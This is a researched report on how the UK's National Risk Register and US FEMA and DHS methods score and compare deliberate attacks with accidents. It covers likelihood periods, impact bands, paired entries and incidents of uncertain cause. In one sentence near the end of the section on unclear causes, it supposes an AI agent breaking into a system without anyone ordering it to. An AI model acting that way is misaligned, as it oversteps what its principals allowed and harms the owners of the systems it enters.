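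In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities in assessing terrorism risk. They were responding partly to criticism of a US government assessment of bioterrorism that used an *event tree*, a diagram that breaks an attack into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen, choosing a target and avoiding detection, and gives each a probability. A committee of the US National Research Council had objected in 2008 that terrorists make decisions and should not be treated like failing machine parts. Ezell and colleagues thought no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism, but that probabilistic analysis could be useful alongside others.

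The case for probabilities is strongest if they describe the analyst's uncertainty rather than a fixed property of the attacker. An analyst can give a group a 10% chance of attacking in the next two years, just as a political forecaster can give odds on whether a president will sign a bill, even though the president is free to choose. The analyst can also give different odds for different levels of protection, which partly answers the objection that attackers adapt. Such estimates are close to what a register needs, provided officials revise them when defences or intelligence change.

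The two approaches can also be combined. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed that defenders assign probabilities to an attacker's goals and beliefs, work out what the attacker would do in each case, and combine the results into a probability of attack. Officials could enter that probability in a register, but they would have to make many more judgements for each entry. This may be worthwhile for a few of the most serious attacks, but it would be a lot of work to do for every one.

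Brown and Cox preferred plans that work reasonably well across a range of probabilities. Planning for consequences that several risks share follows similar reasoning. A proposal in evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) goes further. Once officials had established that a risk was plausible, they would no longer use its likelihood to prioritise it. Some other countries already score the plausibility of attacks instead of their probability. The proposal would avoid false precision, but officials would lose a reason to prepare more for an attack with a 20% chance than for an equally harmful one with a 0.5% chance.

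The record of attacks is unlikely to show quickly how accurate the British scores are. Suppose officials give each of 20 unrelated attack scenarios a 3% chance of happening within two years. If they are right, there is a 54% chance that none happens in that time. If the true chance is only 1% each, this rises to 82%, so two quiet years would be weak evidence that officials had scored the attacks too high. The chances of ten quiet years would be 5% and 37%, so a decade without an attack would be much stronger evidence, but by then the attackers and their targets would have changed.

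## How both kinds of risk are placed on one matrix

Officials score the likelihood of an attack or accident, then how much harm it would do, and plot both scores on one chart, the matrix. Likelihood runs along the bottom and impact up the side, so the gravest risks are towards the top right. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity planners, identifies a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as two of these risks in the 2026 register. Officials rated both as catastrophic in impact and high in likelihood.

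### Seven kinds of harm

Officials use the same impact scale for every risk, whatever its cause. They give a mark from 0 to 5 for the impact on each of seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, international relations and people's behaviour, including public outrage. Each mark depends on how widespread, severe and lasting the harm could be in the reasonable worst-case scenario. Officials then combine the marks into an *impact score* from 1 to 5. The UK Government has published example bands for three of the measures used to set these marks.

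| Score | Label | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

Casualties are people who are injured or fall ill, physically or mentally. The first two casualty bands overlap in the published table. The first should probably end at 16, since the other casualty limits are double those for deaths.

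Each band for deaths starts at about five times the level of the one below, while each band for cost starts at ten times. Officials therefore put a higher money value on each death in larger disasters, perhaps without meaning to. Near the middle of the band for a score of 2, the scale treats 19 deaths as equal to £32 million of damage, or about £1.7 million per death. Near the middle of the band for a score of 4, it treats 450 deaths as equal to £3.2 billion, or about £7 million per death.

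The top band has no upper limit. A disaster that killed 1,001 people would score 5 for deaths, the same as the pandemic scenario, which has up to 840,000 deaths. If the scale continued in fivefold steps, that pandemic would score 9.

Officials have not published their rule for combining the seven marks. The UK government guide to the 2026 edition describes impact as driven by the most severe consequences, which suggests that officials do not simply average the marks. A disaster with a 5 for essential services, a 4 for the economy, three 1s and two 0s would average only 1.7, although its worst effects would be catastrophic. If the worst marks dominate, a disaster can score highly even if it kills few people. In 2026 officials raised the impact score of a water infrastructure failure to 5 because further analysis showed that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had expected.

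Estimates of impact can be as wrong as estimates of likelihood. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report on risk planning, says the 2017 register had a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, such as new coronaviruses. Officials expected up to 100 deaths, which would score 3 on today's scale. By 18 November 2021 the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19.

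Intent can also affect the impact score. Public outrage and violations of international law both count as harm, and a sabotaged power station would probably score higher on them than one that broke down. But most of the scale covers effects that do not depend on motive, such as deaths and lost electricity, so impact is the better axis for comparing attacks with accidents.

### Reading the matrix

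Like the likelihood scale, the impact scale is logarithmic, so each step multiplies the harm instead of adding a fixed amount. The matrix's boxes grow larger towards the top right as a reminder of this.

Since likelihood and deaths both rise about fivefold with each step, a risk can move one box right and one box down without much changing the expected number of deaths. A 2.4% chance of 500 deaths and a 12% chance of 100 deaths both give 12 expected deaths. The first would score 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and the second the reverse. The same move does change the expected financial damage. A 2.4% chance of £3 billion in damage comes to £72 million, twice as much as a 12% chance of £300 million.

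Two risks in the same box can also differ widely in expected deaths. A risk with a likelihood score of 3 and an impact score of 4 for deaths could have anywhere from 2 to 50 expected deaths over the assessment period.

Officials mark their uncertainty with lines only on the small charts in the individual entries. The national matrix shows each risk as just a number in a box, so readers who look at nothing else cannot tell that one score comes from decades of river measurements and the one beside it from a judgement about an enemy's plans.

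### Two years against five

The Cabinet Office says it scores malicious and non-malicious risks on one scale to allow "like-for-like comparison". But officials judge the likelihood of attacks over two years and of accidents over five, so equal scores do not mean equal chances over the same period.

Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of happening in two years, and a 95% chance of not happening. Five years is two and a half times as long. If the danger stays constant, the chance of at least one attack in five years is:

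1 − 0.95^2.5 = 0.12, or 12%

The table converts every band this way. Each published band is the chance of an accident within five years or of an attack within two years.

| Likelihood score | Published band | Chance of an attack with this score over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 2.5–12% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 12–51% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 51% |

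Over five years, an attack is usually two to two and a half times as likely as an accident with the same published percentage. Many attacks would get a higher score if officials judged them over five years. An attack that now scores 3 would move up to 4 if its two-year chance is above about 2%, and one that now scores 4 would move up to 5 if its chance is above about 11%.

In the 2025 register, officials put conventional attacks on infrastructure in the same matrix cell as coastal, river and surface-water flooding, with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4. However, likelihood is assessed over five years for floods and two years for attacks. If a flood and an attack each had a 2% chance of happening in those periods, the flood would happen about once in 250 years and the attack about once in 100.

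The government says it uses the shorter period because malicious threats can change much more quickly. An attack with a 4% chance over the next two years would still have a 4% chance over five years if the group behind it disbanded after the second year and nobody took its place. The five-year chance would be 9.7% if the danger stayed constant, and 15% if it doubled after two years. To convert the two-year figure into a five-year one, officials would need to know which of these cases to expect, and they have little intelligence about what attackers will want in four years' time.

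That is a good reason not to score attacks over five years, but officials could convert the five-year estimates for accidents to two years. A flood with a 4.9% chance over five years has about a 2% chance over two if the yearly odds stay the same, which is fairly safe to assume for floods over such a short time. Officials could keep the five-year estimates for planning and use the two-year figures on the matrix. They used two years for both kinds of risk in the 2019 assessment, although the House of Lords committee noted that the 2017 register had rated pandemics over five.

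Weak defences also count on different axes for attacks and natural hazards. Officials count the power grid's vulnerability towards the likelihood of a cyber attack. For a solar storm, the likelihood is mainly that of the storm itself, and a fragile grid raises the impact. If engineers made the grid harder to hack and better able to withstand a storm, the attack would move left on the matrix and the storm would move down.

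The case for a single matrix is mostly practical. The UK government wants businesses and emergency planners to compare different dangers and decide which to prepare for first, which is easier with one chart than with two. The unequal periods make only a modest difference on such a coarse scale, since a factor of two and a half is a little over half a step. Assuming steady odds, an accident that scores two points higher than an attack is more likely over any common period. A one-point gap is less reliable, because an attack with a score of 3 could have a 10% chance over five years while an accident with a score of 4 had only a 6% chance. The US National Research Council, however, advised against combining such unlike risks in a common measure.

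### What an average can hide

The government says the sensitive risks it plots as a group have similar exposure and need similar preparation, but a group's average position can hide the attack that matters most.

Suppose one group consists of three attacks, each with a 2% chance of killing 100 people. Judged on deaths alone, each scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and so does the group. A different group contains these three attacks:

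- a 0.5% chance of 5,000 deaths, which scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact
- a 2% chance of 20 deaths, which scores 3 and 2
- a 10% chance of 20 deaths, which scores 4 and 2

The averages are again 3 and 3, so officials would plot both groups at the same point. Yet the expected number of deaths is 6 in the first group and about 27 in the second, almost all of them from one attack. A hospital that prepared for the second group's average impact would plan for at most 200 deaths but could face 5,000.

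The 2025 matrix has a similar problem. The group of cyber attacks on infrastructure, which includes the attack on the electricity grid, has an average impact of 3, while an accidental national blackout has an impact of 5. Officials handled chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks better by dividing them into larger, medium and smaller ones, with impacts of 5, 3 and 2. They could divide cyber attacks on infrastructure in the same way, or publish the range of scores in each group without identifying the targets.

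Averaging also makes changes hard to interpret. In 2025, for example, the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3. The register describes four such attacks, on gas, electricity, civil nuclear sites and fuel supplies. If their scores had been 4, 4, 3 and 3, the average would have been 3.5, which rounds to 4. Lowering one of the 4s to a 3 would bring the average to 3.25 and the published score to 3, even though the other three attacks were as likely as before. The published score could also stay the same while one attack became much more likely and another much less so.

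Some attacks are missing from the matrix, so readers cannot use it to judge how much of the UK's total risk comes from attacks. In the 2025 edition, the UK Government described a conventional attack on the UK mainland but gave it no number on the matrix. Officials also removed the chart from the entry for a malicious drone incident, and the numbers in the key skip from 21 to 23.

### Two outside reviews

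The Lords committee and the Royal Academy of Engineering both examined the method in 2021, before officials introduced the five-year period. The committee heard 85 witnesses and read a restricted version of the NSRA, so it could check their evidence against the assessment. It concluded that scoring likelihood and impact "may be misleading" and could give officials false confidence in their priorities. It also found a bias against unlikely disasters with very large impacts.

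The top band for impact has no upper limit, which adds to that bias. A 0.1% chance of 500,000 deaths is 500 expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance of 2,000 deaths is 2. Both would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so they would share the top left box.

The House of Lords committee found that the government withheld information too readily, leaving local responders, volunteers and companies without what they needed to prepare. Some of the missing information concerns vulnerability. Hall (2023), who wrote a book on resilience, thought it reasonable to expect a profile of the country's vulnerabilities in the classified assessment. One witness told the committee that the matrix also leaves out how easily the country could reduce a risk. A danger in the top right corner might be easy to reduce, while a smaller one might have no remedy.

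The Royal Academy of Engineering drew on 17 case studies, many from industry, and made 13 recommendations. Its public report, *Building resilience*, advises organisations to base decisions more on impact and preparedness and less on likelihood. That advice would make the mismatch between the two-year and five-year periods matter less, because it affects only the likelihood scores. The Academy also wanted anyone who uses a matrix to define its axes clearly. The government states the two periods beside its matrix but does not warn readers that equal likelihood scores mean different chances.

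In one of the case studies, the oil company Shell chooses the time horizon of its scenarios according to the decisions they will inform. Some run to 2100, and after Covid-19 it produced shorter ones about the crisis. The register could instead set its time horizons this way, based on what planners need to decide. A council considering a sea wall needs to look decades ahead, whether the flood would be accidental or deliberate, while a police force planning next year's patrols does not.

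The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022) accepted the "spirit" of the Lords report. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, officials drew on both reviews when they adopted the five-year period and made the 2023 edition more open, and they added a measure of harm to the government's ability to deliver services. The more frequent updates since 2025 also fit the committee's advice. The Academy says that the government adopted many of its recommendations, but officials kept the matrix and described the fundamentals of the method as unchanged. They also made attacks and accidents harder to compare by lengthening only one of the two periods.

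Links between risks are still hard to show on any such chart. Suppose a severe storm and a regional power failure each have a 4% chance over five years. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.16%, which scores 1. If half of all such storms bring down the power network, the chance of both is at least 2%, which scores 3. In either case, officials could give each risk the same position on the matrix. The Lords committee said the assessment failed to account for such cascades, and the Academy recommended bringing the owners of different risks together to look for them. In the guide to the 2026 register, the UK government advises companies to check whether their plans would work if power and water failed at the same time, but it plots the two failures separately.

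## Entries listed twice, once as attack and once as failure

The UK's register has separate entries for some disruptions, one for when an attacker causes them and one for when something breaks by itself. These *paired entries* cover electricity, gas, banking, water, data centres and telecommunications. Space services and dangerous pathogens also have an entry for natural causes.

The table shows the main pairs, with scores for likelihood first and impact second. The scores come from the 2026 matrix in the UK government's guide, or from the 2025 register where marked. An asterisk means officials published only an average for a group of attacks. Where officials name no owner, the table lists the department responsible for the sector.

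| Disruption | Lead department | Attack | Accident or failure | Natural cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National power | Energy | Cyber attack shuts down the transmission system: 4, 3* | Transmission system fails completely: 3, 5 (2025) | – |
| Regional power | Energy | Physical attack on a major site: 3, 4* | Network fails in several regions, probably after extreme weather: 3, 3 | – |
| Gas | Energy | Physical attack (3, 4*) or cyber attack (4, 3*) cuts supply | Technical failure or accident cuts supply in winter: 3, 4 | – |
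| Retail bank | Treasury | Cyber attack takes one bank offline: 4, 3* | One bank's technology fails: 3, 3 | – |
| Financial networks | Treasury | Cyber attack stops one network for at least a week: 4, 3* | One network's technology fails: 5, 3 | – |
| Water | Environment | Malware disables a water company's controls: 4, 3* | Treatment works fail in one region: 4, 5 | – |
| Data infrastructure | Science and technology | Cyber attack on one or more data centres: 4, 3* | National disruption to data infrastructure: 4, 4 | – |
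| Telecommunications | Science and technology | Cyber attack on a major network: 4, 3* | One region loses all phone and internet connections: 3, 3 | – |
| Space services | Science and technology | Hostile state disrupts satellites: 4, 4 | Debris sets off a chain of collisions: 4, 4 | Severe space weather: 4, 4 |
| Pathogens | Home Office (attack), health (pandemic) | Release of a biological agent: 3, 5* if large and 4, 2* if small (2025) | Influenza-type virus escapes from a laboratory: 1, 2 | Pandemic from an unknown pathogen: 4, 5 |

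### How closely the pairs match

The retail bank entries are among the closest matches. In the UK government's 2025 register, the attack takes a bank offline for at least two days, with a partial outage for two more. The failure also ends with two days of partial outage. The gas entries are similar, since engineers would need about three months to restore the damaged infrastructure in either case. The gas accident entry seems to contain a drafting error, because officials wrote that households in the affected region would keep their gas, then described deaths in "the region without gas".

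The telecommunications entries differ much more. In the Cabinet Office's *Simultaneous loss of all fixed and mobile forms of communication*, a storm or flood cuts off one region. The attack hits a major national provider and affects millions of customers for up to 72 hours, and possibly for weeks or months. A software fault can also disrupt a national network, as happened to the mobile operator O2 in December 2018 when a certificate expired. Officials mention software failures only as a variation in the entry for the attack.

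The most likely failure in the table is that of financial market infrastructures, the networks that process payments and trades. The Record, a cyber security news outlet, pointed out that officials rated this failure as more likely than cyber attacks in the 2023 edition. But many attacks would fall in the same likelihood band if officials judged them over five years, as they did the failure.

In 2026, officials raised the impact of a regional water failure from minor to catastrophic. The cyber attack on a water company has an impact of only 3, or moderate. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new entries for cyber attacks on water, data and policing all have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. Those are also the average scores for all cyber attacks on infrastructure, so they may describe the group rather than each attack. The 3 is therefore weak evidence that an attack would do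 less harm than a failure.

In the new data infrastructure attack, somebody breaks into one or more colocation data centres, where many companies keep their servers. The attacker could steal customer records and trade secrets. Companies might get their systems running again within days or weeks but need years to restore the information. The accidental entry scores one point higher for impact, although here too the attack's own score may be hidden in the average.

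The "digital resilience failure" scenario, which Defence Online (2026) links to the CrowdStrike outage, disrupts communications, emergency services, transport, border control and banks all at once, and many smartphones stop working. Its likelihood could be anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic, so it could belong in any of nine of the matrix's 25 boxes.

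This entry has no exact counterpart among the published attacks, which officials mostly divide by sector. But an attacker could cause a similar outage through a software update. In 2017 Russian military hackers spread the NotPetya malware through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, disabling computers at companies around the world.

### Space services and pathogens

Officials now give all three space entries the same rating, a likelihood of 5–25% and a significant impact. A year earlier they scored the accident 2 for likelihood and 3 for impact, the attack 3 and 4, and space weather 4 and 4. Their estimate of the accident's likelihood has therefore risen at least fivefold, from under 1% to 5–25%. The government's guide mentions the country's growing reliance on satellites, which explains a higher impact but not a higher likelihood.

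The attack and failure entries differ more in their causes than in their scores. In the accidental scenario, debris hits a satellite and creates more debris, which hits others. A hostile state could jam signals for a few minutes or destroy a satellite that takes years to replace, and would try to avoid blame. Forecasters may be able to give some warning of a solar storm, but a hostile state has good reason not to reveal an attack in advance.

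The three pathogen entries are much further apart. In the laboratory scenario, a virus escapes and spreads through close contact, but the outbreak stays local because health workers trace the contacts within weeks and antiviral drugs work. A laboratory escape that led to a pandemic would presumably fall under the pandemic entry, so the low score for laboratories covers only escapes that officials contain. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, and most of the medical response would have been the same either way.

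### Electricity as an attack and as a failure

The two national blackout scenarios are almost identical. Both are set in winter, when demand is high, and every customer without a backup generator loses power at once.

Officials published only an average score for the group of cyber attacks that includes a deliberate blackout. The group also includes attacks on hospitals, ports, fuel supplies and the government itself. Its average is very different from the score for an accidental blackout, with a higher likelihood and less harm, but this doesn't reliably show that a deliberate blackout is more likely or less harmful.

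An attack on the electricity network should have at least as high an impact as an accident. Officials expect engineers to reconnect small areas within hours, build a stable "skeletal network" within a few days and restore full power within seven days. They warn that recovery could take longer after an attack, depending on its sophistication and the damage.

The two entries have the same response section, which calls for fuel for priority users, communications that work without mains power, humanitarian aid and support for victims. In its update on the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government says the energy department would lead the response to a national power outage, working with the National Energy System Operator, which runs the grid. Other departments would handle the effects on their own sectors, such as hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate.

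An attack would add work that the public entry leaves out. Engineers would have to check that the attacker no longer had access before trusting the control systems, since someone still inside could cut the power again. Investigators would want to copy data from the same computers that engineers needed to restart. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, staff restored it within hours by operating switches by hand, but had to run parts of the network manually for much longer.

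Officials have also scored a physical attack on the grid, and the closest match among the failures is the regional one. After an attack, most customers would have power again within 24 hours, but repairs to the damaged site could take six to twelve months. After a storm, most would be reconnected within hours. The group of risks that includes the physical attack scores one point higher for impact than the regional failure, but the group also includes an attack on a nuclear site, so the higher score is weak evidence that an attack on the grid would have a greater impact.

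### Entries in the wrong place

The 2025 register lists a "malicious drone incident" among accidents and systems failures, as the 2023 edition did, although officials explicitly assume the person flying the drone has malicious intent. The entry refers to the drone sightings that closed Gatwick Airport in December 2018. Police never charged anyone over them, and intent was never established. Officials also say they plan for negligent use of drones, which may help explain this classification.

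Several other entries cover both deliberate and accidental causes without being paired. Officials list pilot suicide as a variation of an aviation accident and "a deliberate incident" as a variation of a dam collapse. They treat arson as one possible cause of a major fire. The entry on radioactive goods covers goods that are lost, stolen or badly transported. It includes "non-malicious targeted theft", which presumably means theft by someone who does not want to expose anyone to radiation.

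In the nuclear miscalculation scenario, a state misunderstands another state's intentions and launches a nuclear strike. The strike is deliberate but results from a mistake. Officials file the scenario under conflict and instability, but the entry does not show whether they count it as malicious and judge its likelihood over two years, or count it as non-malicious and judge it over five.

A single entry for several causes can be enough if firefighters or rescuers would do the same work whatever the cause. But officials still have to decide which causes to include in the likelihood and what period it covers, and readers often can't tell what they decided.

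### Emergencies with an unclear cause

Officials know they may not recognise an attack at first. In the 2025 scenario for a cyber attack on ports, they assume nobody can initially tell it was malicious. In the telecommunications scenario, they warn that the cause and the attacker may be hard to establish. Four recent emergencies show how much this uncertainty matters to the people responding.

**The CrowdStrike outage.** On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed, disrupting airlines, banks and British doctors' surgeries. Many people reasonably suspected a cyber attack because so many computers had failed at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and within about six hours its chief executive had publicly ruled out an attack.

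CrowdStrike led the technical response because it had made the error and knew how to reverse it, while the Cabinet Office coordinated the response within the UK government. Knowing that the update was to blame meant staff could delete one faulty file and restart. If attackers had been responsible, companies might have needed to disconnect their machines and search for intruders. Searching for an attacker in this case would have delayed the repair. Criminals also exploited the confusion by offering fake fixes, so the accident created opportunities for attacks.

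CrowdStrike published its full technical explanation on 6 August. The update made the software look for a 21st input when it had received only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have. CrowdStrike needed that explanation to prevent a repeat, but companies could restart their computers without it.

A transformer fire at the North Hyde substation in west London late on 20 March 2025 closed Heathrow Airport for most of the next day, disrupting more than 270,000 passengers' journeys. The Metropolitan Police had found no sign of foul play, but put its counter-terrorism command in charge of enquiries because the fire had affected critical infrastructure. By the evening of 21 March, police no longer considered the fire suspicious.

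Waiting to learn what had started the fire probably did Heathrow little harm. Firefighters had to put it out and engineers had to switch the airport to its other power supplies either way. The switch took hours because staff had to reconfigure the airport's internal network and check its systems before planes could fly safely.

Investigators needed more than three months to find the technical cause. In July the National Energy System Operator reported that moisture had most likely entered part of the transformer and caused an electrical fault. Tests had shown high moisture in 2018, but National Grid, which owned the substation, had not dealt with it. Better maintenance would probably have prevented the fire, but extra guards would not have. Until the cause was clear, operators of similar substations could not be sure which they needed more.

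**The blackout in Spain and Portugal.** At 12.33pm Spanish time on 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. Politicians and commentators raised the possibility of a cyber attack. The next day, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said it had found no intrusion into its control systems, but a Spanish judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage and the prime minister declined to rule out any cause.

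The two countries' grid operators led the recovery. They restarted power stations and reconnected the network step by step without knowing why it had failed, and had restored nearly all supplies by the next morning. Seven weeks later, a Spanish government committee reported that excessive voltage had caused power stations to disconnect one after another. It found weaknesses in companies' security but no evidence of a cyber attack.

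Uncertainty about the blackout cost more after power was restored. Red Eléctrica kept more gas-fired power stations running to control the voltage, which made electricity more expensive, and continued to do so after the committee reported. Much of what British officials learned from the blackout about restarting a grid would apply equally after an attack.

On 26 January 2025 a fibre-optic cable under the Baltic Sea between Latvia and Sweden broke. Swedish authorities seized a cargo ship, the *Vezhen*, and prosecutors began investigating aggravated sabotage. After eight days they concluded that bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship had caused the ship's anchor to damage the cable, and they released the ship. The cable's operator had meanwhile rerouted most traffic.

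The delay mainly affected the ship's owner and crew. Investigators could have lost their best evidence if the ship had left, so it made sense to treat the damage as a possible attack until they knew more. In a blackout, by contrast, engineers can usually restore power and preserve evidence at the same time.

Investigators can't always tell whether cable damage was deliberate. Two Baltic cables broke in November 2024 after a Chinese ship, the *Yi Peng 3*, dragged its anchor over them. In April 2025 Sweden's accident investigators said they could not determine whether the crew had done so on purpose. The UK's register lists the total loss of transatlantic cables only under state threats, with no separate entry for an accident, even though fishing gear and anchors cause most cable damage worldwide.

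In all four cases, people could begin most of the emergency work before they knew the cause. The cause mattered more for repairing software, detaining suspects and preventing a repeat. If an AI agent broke into a system without anyone ordering it to, the intrusion could be harder still to classify, because investigators might fully explain how it happened and still find no person with hostile intent.

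### Double counting and hidden totals

Listing the same outcome in separate entries can make it seem more or less likely than it is, and the two electricity entries could do both. In the entry for an accidental national blackout, officials list a cyber attack as a possible cause, alongside extreme weather and technical faults, even though the attack has its own entry. They do not explain whether the accident's likelihood score includes attacks.

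Suppose faults and weather have a 3% chance of causing a national blackout within five years, and attackers have another 3% chance. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one blackout is:

1 − 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.059, or 5.9%

If officials exclude attacks from the accident entry, each cause has a 3% chance over five years and would score 3, but no single entry would show that the total scores 4. If they include attacks, the accident entry already gives the correct total, 5.9%, and anyone who combines it with the attack entry counts attacks twice and gets 8.7%. Readers can't tell from the published score of 3 for an accidental blackout in 2025 whether officials included attacks, because they don't know the underlying percentage.

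The three space entries can have an even larger combined likelihood that their separate scores do not show. Suppose each has a 10% chance in its own assessment period. Over five years, the attack's chance rises to 23% if the danger stays constant, while the accident and the solar storm remain at 10%. The chance that at least one of the three happens is then 38%, which would score 5, although each entry scores 4. The lowest and highest figures in the published band give a range of 21% to 73%. These calculations assume that the three are independent and that their likelihoods do not overlap.

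A government might also know the overall frequency of an event better than the frequency of attacks or accidents alone. Suppose a country has recorded ten serious cable breaks in 20 years, or one every two years on average. Investigators attributed six to accidents and two to sabotage, and could not explain the other two. Sabotage therefore caused between two and four of the breaks, and its estimated frequency could double depending on how officials classify the unexplained cases. If they leave those cases out of both entries, they miss a fifth of the breaks.

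The usual reply is that officials plan for the consequences that different entries share, not for each entry in isolation. Paired entries then cannot lead the government to count the same ambulance or fuel tanker twice, because planners look at what an emergency would require rather than adding up the risks.

This reply works well for deciding what a response needs, but less well for deciding how much to spend. Suppose a backup system would prevent £100 million of damage in a blackout, and the chance of a blackout over five years is 3% from accidents alone and 5.9% with attacks included. The system is worth £3 million if the department counts only accidents, and £5.9 million if it counts both. A department that considered only accidents could therefore reject a £4 million system that was worth buying.

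It also depends on whether organisations have plans that work for several causes. The National Audit Office found that the centre of government did not fully know whether sectors would use specific or general plans in a severe space weather emergency, and that officials had done little to test those plans in exercises. The right equipment is not enough if its owners expect different instructions for an attack and an accident.

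Officials could keep the separate entries and add an overall estimate for each major consequence, such as the chance of a nationwide power failure from any cause. They already describe the regional power failure and the regional loss of communications as "cause agnostic", although both scenarios are based mainly on bad weather. The overall estimate would help hospitals and companies decide how much to invest in backup systems, while the separate estimates would still help the energy department choose between better maintenance and stronger security.

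Secrecy would limit how precisely officials could publish such a total. If they published a 3% chance of an accidental blackout and a 5.9% chance from any cause, readers could work out the chance of an attack. Publishing only the broad likelihood bands would reveal much less, because an accident score of 3 and a total score of 4 could mean a five-year chance of attack anywhere from almost zero to nearly 25%.

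## How the United States sorts natural, technological and human-caused hazards

The United States has no single public register like the UK's. States, cities and tribes assess their own risks with a method from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), assessed the risks to the whole country in 2011, and FEMA led a revision in 2015. At both levels, officials sort emergencies into natural disasters, accidents and attacks.

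### The three classes

FEMA defines three classes of hazard in its *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201* (third edition, 2018). Natural hazards result from acts of nature, such as hurricanes, earthquakes and pandemics. Technological hazards result from "accidents or the failures of systems and structures", such as chemical spills and dam failures. Human-caused incidents result from "the intentional actions of an adversary", such as a chemical attack or a cyber attack.

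The "human-caused" category therefore excludes accidents, even those that people cause. A technician who floods a town by opening the wrong valve is not an adversary, so the flood counts as a technological hazard. FEMA's scheme is close to the British one, but it splits non-malicious risks into natural and technological hazards. The two schemes also define an attack slightly differently. British officials look for someone who intends harm, while FEMA looks for an adversary who acts on purpose, whether or not that adversary wanted all the harm that followed.

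FEMA does not always follow these definitions. One of its online courses divides hazards into only two groups, natural and "adversarial or human-caused", and puts technological hazards in the second. A major computer system failure, which is technological under FEMA's guide, is therefore human-caused in the course. Georgia's emergency management agency, GEMA, keeps three classes but lists spills and leaks of hazardous material as human-caused, although FEMA's guide gives such spills as an example of a technological hazard. Anyone who compares American plans has to check what "human-caused" covers in each one.

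### From hazards to capability targets

States and other bodies that receive preparedness grants from FEMA complete the agency's Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment every three years.

Officials in a city on a large river, for example, would first choose the threats and hazards that concern them most, considering how likely each is to affect the city and how badly it would strain the emergency services. They might choose a flood (natural), a leak from a chemical plant (technological) and a bomb in a stadium (human-caused).

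They then describe the context of each event, including its place, time and size, because a leak on a weekday morning endangers different people from a leak at night. From this description they estimate the impacts in standard terms, such as how many people would have to leave their homes.

Finally, officials set capability targets. FEMA supplies the wording, and the city fills in the numbers of people and the time allowed. If the flood would force out 30,000 people, the leak 8,000 and the bomb 2,000, the city would base its evacuation target on the flood and might aim to move 30,000 people within 24 hours. The bomb could still determine the target for treating severe injuries. Officials later compare these targets with what the city can do and look for ways to close the gaps.

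Likelihood matters mainly in the first step, and FEMA does not require a numerical score for it. Once an event is on the list, officials plan as though it will happen. A flood that comes once in 20 years and one that comes once in 500 would lead to the same target if they displaced the same number of people.

This means a city doesn't have to estimate how likely someone is to attempt a bombing, but it can't tell from the targets alone whether more buses are worth the money.

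### What counted as a national-level event

DHS took a more numerical approach in its Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA). President Obama had ordered a national preparedness goal in March 2011, and officials needed to know which emergencies the country should be able to handle. The public summary, DHS's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), lists 23 "national-level events", of which nine are natural, four technological or accidental and ten adversarial. FEMA later prepared much more detailed unclassified documentation, *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015).

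For many of these events, DHS set a threshold of harm. An earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire had to cause more than $100 million in direct losses, while a dam failure had to kill at least one person. A cyber attack on data had to cost at least $1 billion, but for one with physical effects, one death or $100 million was enough. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later used the SNRA's economic threshold when grading AI loss of control.

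DHS set no minimum for nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological terrorism, because fear could turn even an attack with few casualties into a national emergency. It counted accidental food contamination only if it put at least 100 people in hospital and required a response in several states. Food poisoning already sends about 128,000 Americans to hospital every year, and DHS wanted to include only exceptional outbreaks.

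Whether an outbreak qualified could therefore depend on intent. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious community contaminated salad bars in an Oregon county with *Salmonella*, making 751 people ill and sending 45 of them to hospital. The outbreak would have been too small and too local for the SNRA as an accident, but it would probably have qualified as an attack. Investigators did not identify it as deliberate until a year later, when the commune collapsed and they found its secret laboratories.

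Thresholds also have a large effect on likelihood. The SNRA's analysts illustrated this with ten invented incidents over ten years, which killed 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 9 and 200 people. With a threshold of one death, there is one incident a year on average, with 22.5 deaths each. With a threshold of 100 deaths, there is one incident in ten years, with 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths a year barely changes:

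1 × 22.5 = 22.5, against 0.1 × 200 = 20

But the frequency falls tenfold, so an official who reads that one hazard is ten times as frequent as another needs to know both thresholds before drawing any conclusion.

### Counting accidents and estimating attacks

DHS measured the likelihood of every event as the number of occurrences a year. For attacks, it counted only successful ones, so a plot did not count if police arrested the group while it was building a device. The SNRA's estimates covered the next three to five years for all three classes, whereas the British estimates covered two years for attacks and five for accidents.

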